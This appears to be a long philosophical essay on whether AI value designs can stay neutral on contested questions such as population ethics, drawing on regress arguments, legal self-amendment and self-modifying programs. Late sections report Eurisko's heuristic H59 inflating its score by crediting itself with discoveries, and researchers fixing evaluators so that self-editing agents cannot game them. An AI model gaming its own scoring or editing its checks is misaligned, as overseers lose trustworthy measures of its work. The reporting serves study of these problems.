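# Whether Any AI Design Can Stay Neutral on Contested Philosophical Questions

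## What it would mean for an AI design to take no side

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in keeping with human intentions and values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part, how to encode a value so that a machine reliably acts on it, and a normative part, which values to encode and who has the right to choose them. The normative part soon raises contested questions, which are philosophical questions that informed people disagree on and have no agreed method for settling, such as whether creating happy people is good in itself.

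A designer may not want to answer a contested philosophical question on everyone else's behalf, and may hope for a neutral system, meaning one that does not favour one answer over the others. Whether any design can achieve this depends a good deal on what counts as favouring.

### Two plans for a distant future

Suppose an AI system is choosing between two plans for the next thousand years. Under the small plan, ten billion people live at a welfare level of 80 on some agreed scale. Under the large plan, the same ten billion live at 78 because they bear the costs of expansion, and another forty billion people come into existence with happy lives at level 60.

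One view, which can be called the addition view, is that adding happy people makes the world better. Its simplest version sums welfare, so the large plan wins by 3,180 billion to 800 billion. On the rival view, which philosophers call person-affecting, what matters is how things go for people who will exist anyway, and creating a happy person is no gain in itself. The forty billion don't count toward the total, so the comparison is between 80 and 78, and the small plan wins. People on the two sides can agree about every fact concerning the plans, so more data about space settlement would not resolve their disagreement.

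A cleverer formula will not satisfy everyone either. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that rests on four conditions:

- Quality: some very happy, perfectly equal population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone happier while also adding lives with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
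- Inequality aversion: for any happy group there is some larger, worse-off group such that levelling everyone to a given point between the two is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
- Egalitarian dominance: of two equal populations of the same size, the one with higher welfare is better.

If we make the members of the very happy population a little happier and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living, the result is no worse by dominance addition. If we then level everyone to a point just above the added people, the result is again no worse, by inequality aversion. Raising everyone slightly is then a strict improvement by egalitarian dominance. The final population, whose lives are all barely worth living, is therefore better than the very happy one, which the quality condition forbids. So every complete ranking of populations violates at least one of the four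 conditions, and an objective function of the usual kind is a complete ranking. The summing version of the addition view violates the quality condition.

The problem also arises for systems that don't make thousand-year plans. One of Eckersley's examples is software that helps a health service allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests. Such software trades off the life span, quality of life and fertility of many people, whether or not anyone has written the trade-off down.

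### Where an answer gets into the machine

A design can take a side most obviously through its objective. Telling the planner to "maximise total welfare" builds in the addition view, and fixing an answer in this way is an object-level commitment. The method used to build a system can also favour some values before anyone chooses between them. Gabriel points out that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, is structured much like moral theories that tell agents to maximise the good. Rights, or the idea that people should simply have enough, fit reinforcement learning less easily. He therefore doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like afterwards.

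A designer can leave the objective open to change. The system then needs a revision procedure, the rule by which it changes its values or beliefs. A fixed rule for reaching or changing answers is a meta-level commitment. (If the system may change that rule too, it needs a rule for doing so, and the regress argument begins there.) *Justice After Identity* (2026) offers as one model the "reflective equilibrium" of the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people adjust their judgments about cases, their general principles and their background theories until these fit together. The result then depends heavily on which of these the system revises when they conflict. A planner that trusts judgments about cases will probably give the addition view less weight, because in its summing form a vast population of lives barely worth living can beat a smaller and very happy one. A planner that prizes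 simple principles may keep the view and reject the judgment. The revision procedure therefore does much to determine the answer, even though neither answer is written into the objective.

A design can take a side in a third way, through the system's starting assumptions. A learner begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it sees any evidence. If all its hypotheses about value score outcomes only by the welfare of people who already exist, the addition view starts at probability zero, and no observation will raise it.

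A designer must also choose whose instructions count. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a system treats people's behaviour as evidence about a goal it does not yet know, and tries to help them reach it. The designer specifies no values, but the forty billion possible people of the large plan have no behaviour for the system to observe. Eckersley notes in a footnote that pooling the preferences of existing agents may already commit a system to person-affecting views, and could lead to what economists call a dictatorship of the present. Gabriel objects more broadly that someone still has to decide whose conduct the system learns from, and whether to leave out people whose conduct is plainly unethical.

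None of these commitments has to be permanent. Lock-in means fixing a commitment so that later agents cannot change it, or can change it only with great difficulty. A planner coded to "maximise total welfare" has an object-level commitment, but that commitment is not locked in if the planner's owners can rewrite the code next year. A planner that blocks every change to its revision procedure for a thousand years has locked in a meta-level commitment. Carrying out a plan can have a similar result, since nobody can undo the creation of the forty billion once they exist.

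### Aim, justification and effect

Political philosophers have debated state neutrality for decades, asking whether a government may favour one conception of the good life over another. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a 2025 paper, takes its definition from Rawls, for whom neutrality may mean that the state does nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine (an overall outlook on life and morality). The paper extends this principle to AI developers.

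Patten's definitions in *Liberal Neutrality* carry over most easily to AI design. A policy breaches neutrality of aim when the state adopts it to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of justification when the fundamental reason for it involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception. It breaches neutrality of effect when, against a suitable baseline, it makes one conception more or less successful and no other policy offsets the difference. For an AI design, an "answer to a contested question" replaces a "conception of the good". An answer succeeds when more people come to hold it, or when the world becomes more like what it recommends.

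A design can meet one of these standards and fail another. A company might program its planner to follow the preferences of living people because it expects the public to tolerate nothing else. The company is not trying to advance the person-affecting view and has no opinion about whether it is true, so the design is neutral between the two views in aim and in justification. But if living people care mostly about themselves, the planner will choose the small plan every time. In Patten's political counterpart, legislators establish the majority religion without judging it true or valuable, because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their intentions pass the test, but establishing a church is plainly not neutral.

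A design's aim and its justification can also differ in whether they take a side. A second company might deliberately build a planner to make the addition view prevail because a competitor's systems already act on that view and a clash between the two companies' systems would be dangerous. The company aims to favour one side, but its reason has nothing to do with population ethics. A third designer gives living people the final word because she believes that merely possible people have no claims on anyone. She aims to give the living control, not to spread her theory, but she justifies the design by that theory.

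Neutrality of effect is the most demanding of the three. According to Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his own theory, but not neutrality of effect or of procedure. Neutrality of procedure is close to what Patten means by neutrality of justification. Patten thinks almost nothing would meet a standard of equal effects, because even legal protection of basic liberties makes things harder for dull and unpopular ways of living. He prefers a fourth standard, neutrality of treatment, which equalises what the state puts in and lets the results differ. For example, a planner might give each view's preferred project the same budget.

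It is also unclear what baseline to judge neutrality against. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) discusses Joseph Raz's example of a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, in which Uruguay has no dealings with either side but could supply a commodity that only one of them lacks. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay must start supplying that side to stay neutral, though most people would say that supplying it breaks neutrality. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, replied that what the parties could rationally expect sets the baseline. Iwasa answers that rational expectations vary with the parties' assumptions, which seems right and creates a problem for the planner. Doing nothing because it cannot rank the two plans may look impartial, but this results in the small plan if no expansion would happen without the planner. Refusing to act is a different kind of intervention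 if people were already expanding and needed only its cooperation.

Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality, while *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites him as allowing that neutrality can be a matter of degree. The two readings could be reconciled if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a chosen baseline, and Raz saw no rational ground for choosing one baseline over another.

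### Neutral between which positions

In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett defines neutrality relative to a set of citizens and a set of disputes. An action is neutral if it does not treat those citizens differently on the basis of those disputes. Without both sets, "neutral" has no definite meaning. Likewise, calling a machine such as a planner neutral is incomplete until someone specifies which positions it is neutral between, and in what sense.

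The number of views on the list matters, as an example in Iwasa's paper shows. Two people want a good supplied at levels −4 and 6, so a state that supplies 1 is equally far from both. Then a third person arrives who wants 1. Supplying 1 now gives the newcomer exactly what they want, and no level is equally distant from all three. The state can come closer to equal treatment by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. A planner that chooses a population halfway between the small plan and the large one has the same problem once someone believes the halfway figure is correct.

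Someone also has to draw up the list of sides. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a study of how people judge AI answers on political issues, concedes that people may disagree about who should be included as a side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a restricted principle under which the state stays neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. The principle is coherent, but applying it to population ethics would require deciding whether reason can rank the addition view and its rival, which philosophers also dispute.

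Some critics conclude that neutrality is self-defeating, since any case for it draws on values that somebody rejects. Patten replies that neutrality can be a "downstream" value, meaning that people may have partisan reasons, such as fairness, for staying neutral within a limited range of disputes. This makes the idea coherent, but it also means that a neutral planner would rest on a commitment that is not neutral.

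### Wei Dai's test

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, has proposed a less ambitious goal than neutrality. He urges researchers to look for safety schemes that do not depend on controversial philosophical ideas. If a scheme seems likely to have a hidden dependency, he wants them to explain why it leads to a good or at least acceptable outcome under each plausible position that people currently hold. His example is that a scheme should turn out acceptably whether or not moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is right.

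Let *P* be the set of positions, *v_p(S)* the value of scheme *S*'s outcome under position *p*'s ranking, and *t_p* the lowest value acceptable under *p*. *S* passes Wei Dai's test if *v_p(S)* ≥ *t_p* for every *p* in *P*. This test doesn't require a way to compare gains across positions, unlike neutrality of effect, which would require *S* to benefit or harm every position equally relative to a baseline.

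A design can pass this test of neutrality and still take a position. The planner might have a third option, in which the original ten billion live at 79.5 and ten billion newcomers live at 60. On the addition view, this option secures a quarter of the gain that the large plan offers over the small one, and on the person-affecting view it avoids three quarters of the loss. It leans towards the person-affecting side but might still pass, if people on both sides could live with it. Someone who regards every missing happy life as a grave loss might not, because the option leaves out thirty billion of them. The result depends heavily on the thresholds and on the word "plausible", which lets the designer leave positions out. A scheme that contains philosophical commitments can also pass, provided that nothing terrible follows if they are false.

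Some designs do fail this test. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes "natural alignment", in which an AI keeps or develops values like ours without anyone forcing it to. The paper finds two conditions that could lead to this: moral truths are objective and an AI can discover them, or an AI adopts the moral values that evolved in humans. Even if the first condition holds, the paper gives only a decent chance that the AI's values would agree with ours. A designer who relied on natural alignment would have no plan if neither condition held, so this design fails the test.

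Wei Dai argues against building powerful AI systems that depend on one's own favourite philosophical theory, however good it looks to the person who holds it. He is answering the objection that a philosopher confident in one theory may see no need for neutrality, since other people's disagreement does not prove the theory wrong. He draws on his experience in cryptography, where inventors routinely trust ciphers that an expert can break, and a working attack proves them wrong. Philosophy seldom offers such a proof, because someone whose theory has an ugly implication can always accept the implication.

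Designers could try several ways to build a system that doesn't depend on a contested philosophical position. A self-revising system starts with provisional values and changes them by a set procedure. An idealization procedure, such as long reflection with full information, produces a result that the system treats as what people really value. A self-endorsing procedure selects itself when used to choose among procedures, so the designer might not have to defend it on other grounds. Some systems would give weight to several rival theories and act on a compromise. Others would postpone the choice by keeping many outcomes possible, or would protect people's power to shape the future without judging how they use it. A learner with a broad enough prior would rely on evidence to settle the matter. Finally, a system could give balanced answers and leave contested questions to people, which for the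 planner means the people alive at the time.

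## The regress argument: a system that revises its values needs a rule for revising them

Suppose the designer of the thousand-year planner does not want to make either view of population permanent. She gives the planner provisional values and a procedure for revising them, and lets it change both. The planner then needs a rule for changing the procedure, and another rule for changing that one if it can also change. According to the regress argument, a self-revising design is never free of commitments, because there is always another rule that somebody had to choose.

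The regress argument has two versions. The causal version concerns what makes a revision happen, and the justificatory version concerns what makes it reasonable. A good reply to one may not answer the other.

### What makes a revision happen

The causal version has four premises:

1. A system's values change only if some process changes them.
2. That process follows a pattern. Given the current values and the evidence, it produces some new values and not others. The pattern is a rule, whether or not anyone has written it down.
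3. If the rule changes as well, some process changes it, and that process follows a rule of its own.
4. A system cannot revise anything before it starts running.

So when the system started, it was running at least one rule it had not chosen. Designers may have written that rule, or it may have come from training or by accident. The second premise is easy to meet, since even a planner that flips a coin every January between the addition view and its rival has a rule that fixes the date, the odds and the two options.

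Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, describes an agent that neither resists nor seeks changes to its values. It maximises one numerical score up to a certain moment and a different score afterwards, and it gains nothing by hastening or blocking the switch. Such a planner could maximise total welfare until a world assembly voted for the person-affecting view, and it would have no motive to interfere with the vote. But the agent is indifferent only to the kinds of update its programmers set it up to accept, so someone has already decided that the assembly's vote counts and that, say, a petition from a rival company does not.

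### What makes a revision reasonable

The justificatory version is about reasons:

1. A revision is reasonable only if there is good reason to trust the rule that produced it.
2. A good reason to trust one rule over its rivals appeals to some standard for judging rules.
3. That standard has rivals too, so it needs a reason in turn.

The chain of reasons can then go on forever, return to an earlier point, or stop at something with no reason behind it. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists these three outcomes among five arguments for suspending judgment, which he credits to later sceptics. Philosophers now call the three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the trilemma relies on the principle that only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs, so anyone who rejects that principle can avoid the trilemma.

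The reasons might never run out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the usual complaint with a bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, and so on without end. Anne now has sugar, nobody has lost any, and the bag seems to have come from nowhere. The philosopher Ricki Bliss, writing about endless chains of things that depend on one another for their existence, replies that such a chain does explain each of its members, and fails only to explain why there is a chain at all. This gap is serious for a designer who wants neutrality, because one endless chain of reasons might support a rule that leads to the addition view, and another might support a rule that leads to its rival. Every link would have its support, but she would find nothing in either chain to help her choose between them.

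Circular justification has a similar weakness. A planner that trusts simple principles might choose a standard for judging rules because it is simple, while a planner that trusts judgments about cases might choose a different standard because it fits those judgments.

The usual response in most of philosophy is to stop the regress at an assumption accepted without proof, and Sextus has two objections to this. First, if a designer may assume that simple principles deserve trust, a rival may also assume that judgments about cases deserve more. Second, if she may assume things without proof, she could assume the addition view directly. The second objection seems too quick. People who disagree about population ethics may still agree on how to handle the disagreement, and an assumption both sides share is a better place to stop than one only one side accepts. The first objection is harder to answer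 when the revision procedure is itself in dispute.

Appealing to an authority does not end the regress either. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, the legal theorist Hans Kelsen argues that God's issuing the Ten Commandments on Mount Sinai does not make them valid unless one already accepts that people ought to obey God. Similarly, the approval of a company's board is a reason to accept a revision procedure only for someone who thinks the board should decide.

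### Acting on a rule

The causal version may also seem to need an endless chain of rules, since a system apparently needs a second rule for applying the first. The classic treatment of this problem is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), in which the Tortoise has Achilles write down a short argument from Euclid. Its premises are that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other (A), and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing (B). The conclusion is that the two sides are equal to each other (Z). The Tortoise then challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z.

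The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept this too, and it agrees, provided he writes it in his notebook as C. The Tortoise then asks why it must accept Z if it accepts A, B and C. Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Then he has to add E. Months later the Tortoise counts a thousand and one steps, with several million to come. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report in an introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic.

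Achilles' mistake is to add premises. The Tortoise doesn't make the inference, and adding sentences to the notebook won't change that. In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies this lesson to minds in general, including artificial ones. He uses "dynamic" for something a physical system does over time, as opposed to data it stores. A mind that believes X and "if X then Y" will conclude Y only if it has the dynamic of adding Y to its beliefs in that situation. Carving true sentences on a rock doesn't give the rock this dynamic.

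A mind also needs dynamics to act on its values. Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" for what a mind is supposed to do. A mind that believes pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle still won't do it without a dynamic that turns beliefs about what is fuzzle into action. Likewise, when it comes to revising itself, a proof that some new source code would be more fuzzle has no effect on a mind that lacks the dynamic of replacing its code with code it believes to be better.

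A reader called Ari objected that the mind would then need a second dynamic to run the first, and a third to run the second. Yudkowsky replied that a dynamic is something that happens, not another statement. This seems right, since a computer's processor does not need an instruction telling it to execute instructions. The causal chain stops at whatever is physically running, but that gives no reason to think the right thing is running. Another reader complained that having to start somewhere does not mean one has started in the right place, and this is the problem in the justificatory version of the regress.

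### The argument in symbols

Let *v* be the system's current values, *r* the rule by which it revises them, and *e* the evidence it receives. If the rule is fixed, only the values change:

next *v* = *r*(*v*, *e*)

If the rule can change too, the state of the system is the pair (*v*, *r*), and an update function *U* produces the next pair:

(next *v*, next *r*) = *U*(*v*, *r*, *e*)

*U* itself stays the same from step to step. To make it revisable, the designer must store it as part of the state, and a further function *U′* then carries out the update:

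(next *v*, next *r*, next *U*) = *U′*(*v*, *r*, *U*, *e*)

Now *U′* is fixed, and making that revisable would take a *U″*.

The essay *Value systematization* describes a process that could serve as *r*, in which a system looks for new concepts that simplify its existing values while preserving as much of them as possible. The essay calls simplicity and conservatism "meta-values". A planner might score each candidate set of values by giving weight *a* to its simplicity and 1 − *a* to its closeness to the planner's current values. The planner would hardly change if *a* were near zero, but with *a* near one it might well end up with something like the summing version of the addition view, since the essay's clearest example of the process is the shift from ordinary moral intuitions to utilitarianism. *a* is part of *r*, and if it can change, *U* includes whatever changes it.

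Adding more levels soon stops making a difference, though. Suppose *U* simply runs whatever rule the system has stored:

*U*(*v*, *r*, *e*) = *r*(*v*, *r*, *e*)

The rule *r* now produces its own successor, as in self-rewriting programs. *U* never changes, but it encodes no view on welfare or simplicity, and the designer would gain almost nothing by making it revisable. Everything that bears on a contested question is in *v* and *r*, and both can change.

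### Always some rule, or one rule for always

The premises of the regress argument establish that at every time some rule governs revision, but the rule may differ from one time to another. People who use the argument sometimes conclude that a single rule governs every revision and never changes, which would lock every self-revising planner into a permanent meta-level commitment. If *G(r, t)* means that rule *r* governs revision at time *t*, this inference goes from ∀*t* ∃*r* *G(r, t)* to ∃*r* ∀*t* *G(r, t)*, which is a fallacy. The same reasoning would lead from the fact that somebody is the oldest person alive at every moment to the false conclusion that one person is always the oldest.

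An extra premise could fill the gap. For example, a designer might burn one rule into hardware that the system cannot alter, or it might be a truth of logic that no rule can authorise its own replacement. The stronger conclusion matters only if the permanent rule has some content. The bare function *U* that runs the stored rule operates at every step, as do the laws of physics, but neither settles the choice between the addition view and its rival.

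### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Otto Neurath, a philosopher in the Vienna Circle, gave the best-known picture of a system in which nothing has to be permanent. His *Protocol Sentences* (1932) compares people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, with no dry dock where they could take it apart and start again with the best materials. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on other planks while they do it, so they can't replace them all at once.

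Neurath was arguing against his colleague Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to rebuild scientific knowledge from immediate experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* describes Neurath's alternative, in which basic reports are about public things, such as Otto's record at 3:17 of having seen a table in the room at 3:15. Scientists may drop even these reports when they conflict with a theory, and keep the theory.

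A planner could treat its revision procedure the same way. For a decade it might rely on its preference for simple principles to reject some of its judgments about cases. It might then rely on the remaining judgments to conclude that its preference for simplicity had misled it. After a century, everything it started with might be gone, even though it was always relying on something.

Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace a hull plank by plank only in dock, never at sea. This point about carpentry does little harm to Neurath's argument, but it suggests a real difficulty, which is that a system may be unable to function while certain parts are missing. A planner that suspended all its rules for weighing evidence could not make any repairs. Software has one advantage over ships here, because the planner can build a modified copy of itself,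 test it and then switch over. But it still has to judge the test by the standards it holds at the time.

### A clause that amends itself

The Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross thought that logic rules out a set of rules in which every rule is replaceable. His example was the clause of a constitution that says how to amend the constitution. Suber argues in "The Dilemma", a chapter of his book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), that if people cannot lawfully use this clause to change itself, then either nobody can lawfully change it or there is a higher rule for changing it, and the same question arises about the higher rule. If they can, the clause must be able to authorise its own repeal, which looks paradoxical.

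Suber reconstructs Ross's reasoning in the chapter *Self-Application*. The existing clause makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets a condition K.1, such as ratification by three quarters of the states within seven years. People now use this clause to adopt a new one, which makes an amendment valid if and only if it meets a different condition, K.2. Each condition permits something that the other forbids. Ross treats the change as a deduction:

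1. If the new clause meets K.1, it becomes valid law.
2. The new clause has met K.1.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid law.

But under the new clause, K.2 alone decides what is valid, and step 1 relies on K.1. The conclusion contradicts a premise, so the deduction is invalid, and Ross infers that the amendment is invalid too. A planner could face the same puzzle if it accepts any revision that two thirds of living people approve, and two thirds of them vote to hand all future revisions to a panel of philosophers. Under the new rule, a popular vote cannot install any revision, including the new rule itself.

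The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered that there is no conflict, because the old procedure applies until the change and the new one applies afterwards. In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber argues that this fails on Ross's own terms. Separating the clauses in time means courts never have to apply both at once, but the new clause still takes its authority from an old clause that it contradicts, and the old clause no longer has any authority once the new one is in force.

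Ross avoided the contradiction by supposing an unwritten rule above the constitution. As Suber explains in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, this rule requires people to obey the authority that the present clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. The unwritten rule never changes, so one rule would govern every revision. Suber objects that the only reason to believe in it is that it would remove the contradiction, and that wanting a law does not show that the law exists. Even if the rule existed, it would give little support to the stronger conclusion. It works like the function *U* that runs whatever rule the system has stored, and it is compatible with almost any constitution.

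Suber thinks that the contradiction is real and that law can function despite it. In his view, laws get their authority from the acceptance of officials and the public, not from valid deductions, and by his count 47 American states had openly amended their amending clauses. He also argues that Ross's model implies there are no valid laws. If every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, each would need an infinite series of earlier laws, which no law has.

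Self-amendment is less of a problem for computers than for courts, because replacing a stored rule is a physical event. The old rule runs, writes the new one into memory and stops, even if the two rules conflict completely. So Ross's argument does not supply the causal version's missing premise. It has more force against the justificatory version. Someone who accepts only the panel rule has no reason to think the planner adopted it properly, and someone who accepts only the voting rule has to explain why a vote should bind people who no longer recognise votes.

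Designers must also decide whether a system can revise its own power of revision. Suber borrows Hart's distinction between a self-embracing power, which can permanently limit or abolish itself, and a continuing power, which cannot. A planner with a self-embracing power could adopt the person-affecting view and then forbid all further revision. A planner with a continuing power could revise anything except its ability to revise. That would keep the question of population open, but only because the designer has made one rule permanent, which also makes the stronger conclusion true of this design.

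### Where the starting point leads

Even if no rule is permanent, someone or something has set the first values, the first rule and the machinery that runs them, and these can determine where the system ends up. For example, a planner might start evenly divided, with a weight of 0.5 on the addition view. It starts with either the case rule, which halves this weight every year, or the principle rule, which halves the distance between the weight and 1 every year. After each yearly update the planner may change rules, and it picks the case rule if the weight is below 0.5 and the principle rule if it is above.

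If the planner starts with the case rule, the weight goes to 0.25, then 0.125, and approaches 0. If it starts with the principle rule, the weight goes to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1. The two versions of the planner have the same initial values and see the same evidence, yet one ends up choosing the small plan and the other the large plan. Neither version has its rule locked in, because evidence that pushed the weight across 0.5 would make the planner change rules. The designer could also leave the policy for choosing rules open to revision.

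The starting point does not always matter this much. Suppose both rules told the planner to hold a referendum in the tenth year and adopt whatever values and revision procedure the voters chose. If people voted the same way in both cases, the two versions would agree from then on, although the referendum would give living people the final say over whether the other forty billion should exist. How much the starting point affects later values depends on the design and cannot be determined from the regress argument alone.

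A designer who does not want to choose the first rule could draw lots. Neurath defended drawing lots when reasons don't settle a question, arguing that making a decision can matter more than which one is made. A fair draw between the case rule and the principle rule would be neutral between the two views of population in aim and justification, but not in effect, because the result would still favor one view. The designer would also still have decided which rules went into the draw.

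## Programs that rewrite their own revision rule

Computer scientists have designed programs that can rewrite the rules they use to rewrite themselves, and have built several of them. These programs are a good test of how little a self-revising design can hold fixed, because their designers wanted as little fixed as possible.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most thorough design, which exists only in theory. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, which may perform poorly, and a program that searches for proofs about the machine's own future.

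The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it takes as given. They describe the hardware, the initial software, the rewards and costs of various events, and the ways the environment may respond. They also state the utility function, the quantity that the machine is supposed to maximise. In Schmidhuber's main example this is the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = expected value of *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)

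Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present step and *T* is the machine's last step. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of the software, each with an attempted proof, and the machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

*u*(rewrite now) > *u*(leave the software as it is)

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the searcher might find later. The left-hand side accounts for all the further rewrites that this one would lead to. The machine therefore needs no separate rule for judging changes to its rules, and Schmidhuber describes all the levels as collapsing into one.

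A rewrite can replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. Schmidhuber writes that there is "no unmodifiable software at all", and exempts only the parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the incoming data. But the machine can adopt a new utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber uses this requirement to answer the worry that the machine might switch to a bogus function that assigns enormous rewards for nothing. The switch would not increase reward as measured by the present function, so the machine could not prove it useful.

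Suppose the thousand-year planner is a Gödel machine whose utility function is total welfare. If it switched to the person-affecting view, it would choose the small plan, which is worth 800 billion by its present function, rather than a plan worth 3,180 billion, so it will not switch. Even a good philosophical argument for the person-affecting view would make no difference unless it showed that switching would produce more total welfare. A threat might show this. If a world assembly was certain to dismantle any planner that counted merely possible people, and this would leave total welfare at 700 billion, the planner could prove that switching would gain 100 billion. It would then adopt the person-affecting view, but only because doing so was better according to the addition view. The machine can change every line of its software, but its initial axioms and utility function determine which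 changes it makes.

The machine must also ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber's looser version accepts a rewrite once the machine proves it is no worse. Under this version, the planner could freely change its views only on matters that don't affect total welfare.

### Eurisko and the heuristic that took the credit

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a working program that revised itself without proofs. Eurisko ran on heuristics, or rules of thumb, and scored each one's worth on a scale up to about 1,000. Lenat did not distinguish between rules about a subject and rules about rules, so heuristics could modify other heuristics.

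One of Eurisko's heuristics recommended generalising any rule that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied this to a rule called H12 by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version seemed relevant more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these told the program never to make that substitution in a heuristic's conditions. It became permanent, so experience had changed how Eurisko revised its own rules.

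Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a space war game in which players design fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Simulated battles showed which designs were better, but Lenat also reviewed the results after about every twelve hours of machine time, deleting heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He credited about 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to Eurisko.

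Eurisko also recorded who or what had created each concept. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, every concept had Lenat's name on it at first, but more and more came to have the name of the heuristic that had produced them. One heuristic, H59, soon reached a worth of nearly 999, and Lenat could not see what it was doing to earn that score. He eventually found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

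This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have altered any ordinary safeguard. Lenat therefore added a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. To stop H59, the meta-level presumably had to include the code that assigned credit. He left the code that chose the next task unprotected because he hoped Eurisko would improve it, but he reports that its changes always caused bugs.

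### Benchmarks in place of proofs

For most software, nobody can prove in advance that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that helps a language model in one setup and confuses it in another. The paper's program therefore tries each change on a benchmark, a set of automatically scored tasks.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, a language model plus code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, chooses one improvement and edits its own code to make it. The new agent, its "child", tries 10 tasks, and more if it does well. The child joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents are more likely to be picked as parents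 if they have high scores and few children. Keeping lower-scoring children is much more permissive than the Gödel machine's rule, and it helped, since the line leading to the best agent on one benchmark included two drops in performance.

That benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original agent made all the edits, progress soon tapered off, so the agents' changes to themselves made them better at making further changes. The SWE-bench scores come from a sample of at most 200 tasks and also guided the search, which could have inflated them. But the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which played no part in its development, so most of the improvement was probably real.

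The agents could edit only their own code. The language model, the benchmark, and the methods for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stayed as the researchers had set them. Zhang and colleagues also suggest giving future systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest, which is close to Lenat's remedy.

Later projects changed what the search rewards. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that the best current agent may not be the one most capable of producing stronger descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the Huxley-Gödel Machine among the successors. That system guides its search by the productivity of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants, but the researchers still chose this measure.

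### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine had one more fixed part, a handwritten set of instructions for diagnosing an agent's failures and proposing an improvement. These instructions were written for coding and worked badly on other tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a system that could change this step too. They observe that adding another system to improve the improver would begin an infinite regress, so a hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the edits, in one program that the meta agent can rewrite in full. The meta agent's initial instruction is to modify any part of the code.

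On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. Their score at predicting whether conferences had accepted AI papers rose from 0% to 71%. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. Still, when the researchers kept the original meta agent unchanged, the typical score stayed at 0%.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the revision procedure itself had improved. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and tested them on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Starting from the original task agent, these meta agents raised its accuracy from 0% to about 62% in 50 rounds, while the original meta agent typically failed to improve it.

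The program could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, it also could not change how parents were chosen. Zhang and colleagues say they kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. The agents did write their own software for tracking performance. In one case they used it to discover that they were accepting 99% of papers, and they corrected the problem. But the scores they tracked came from the fixed evaluator.

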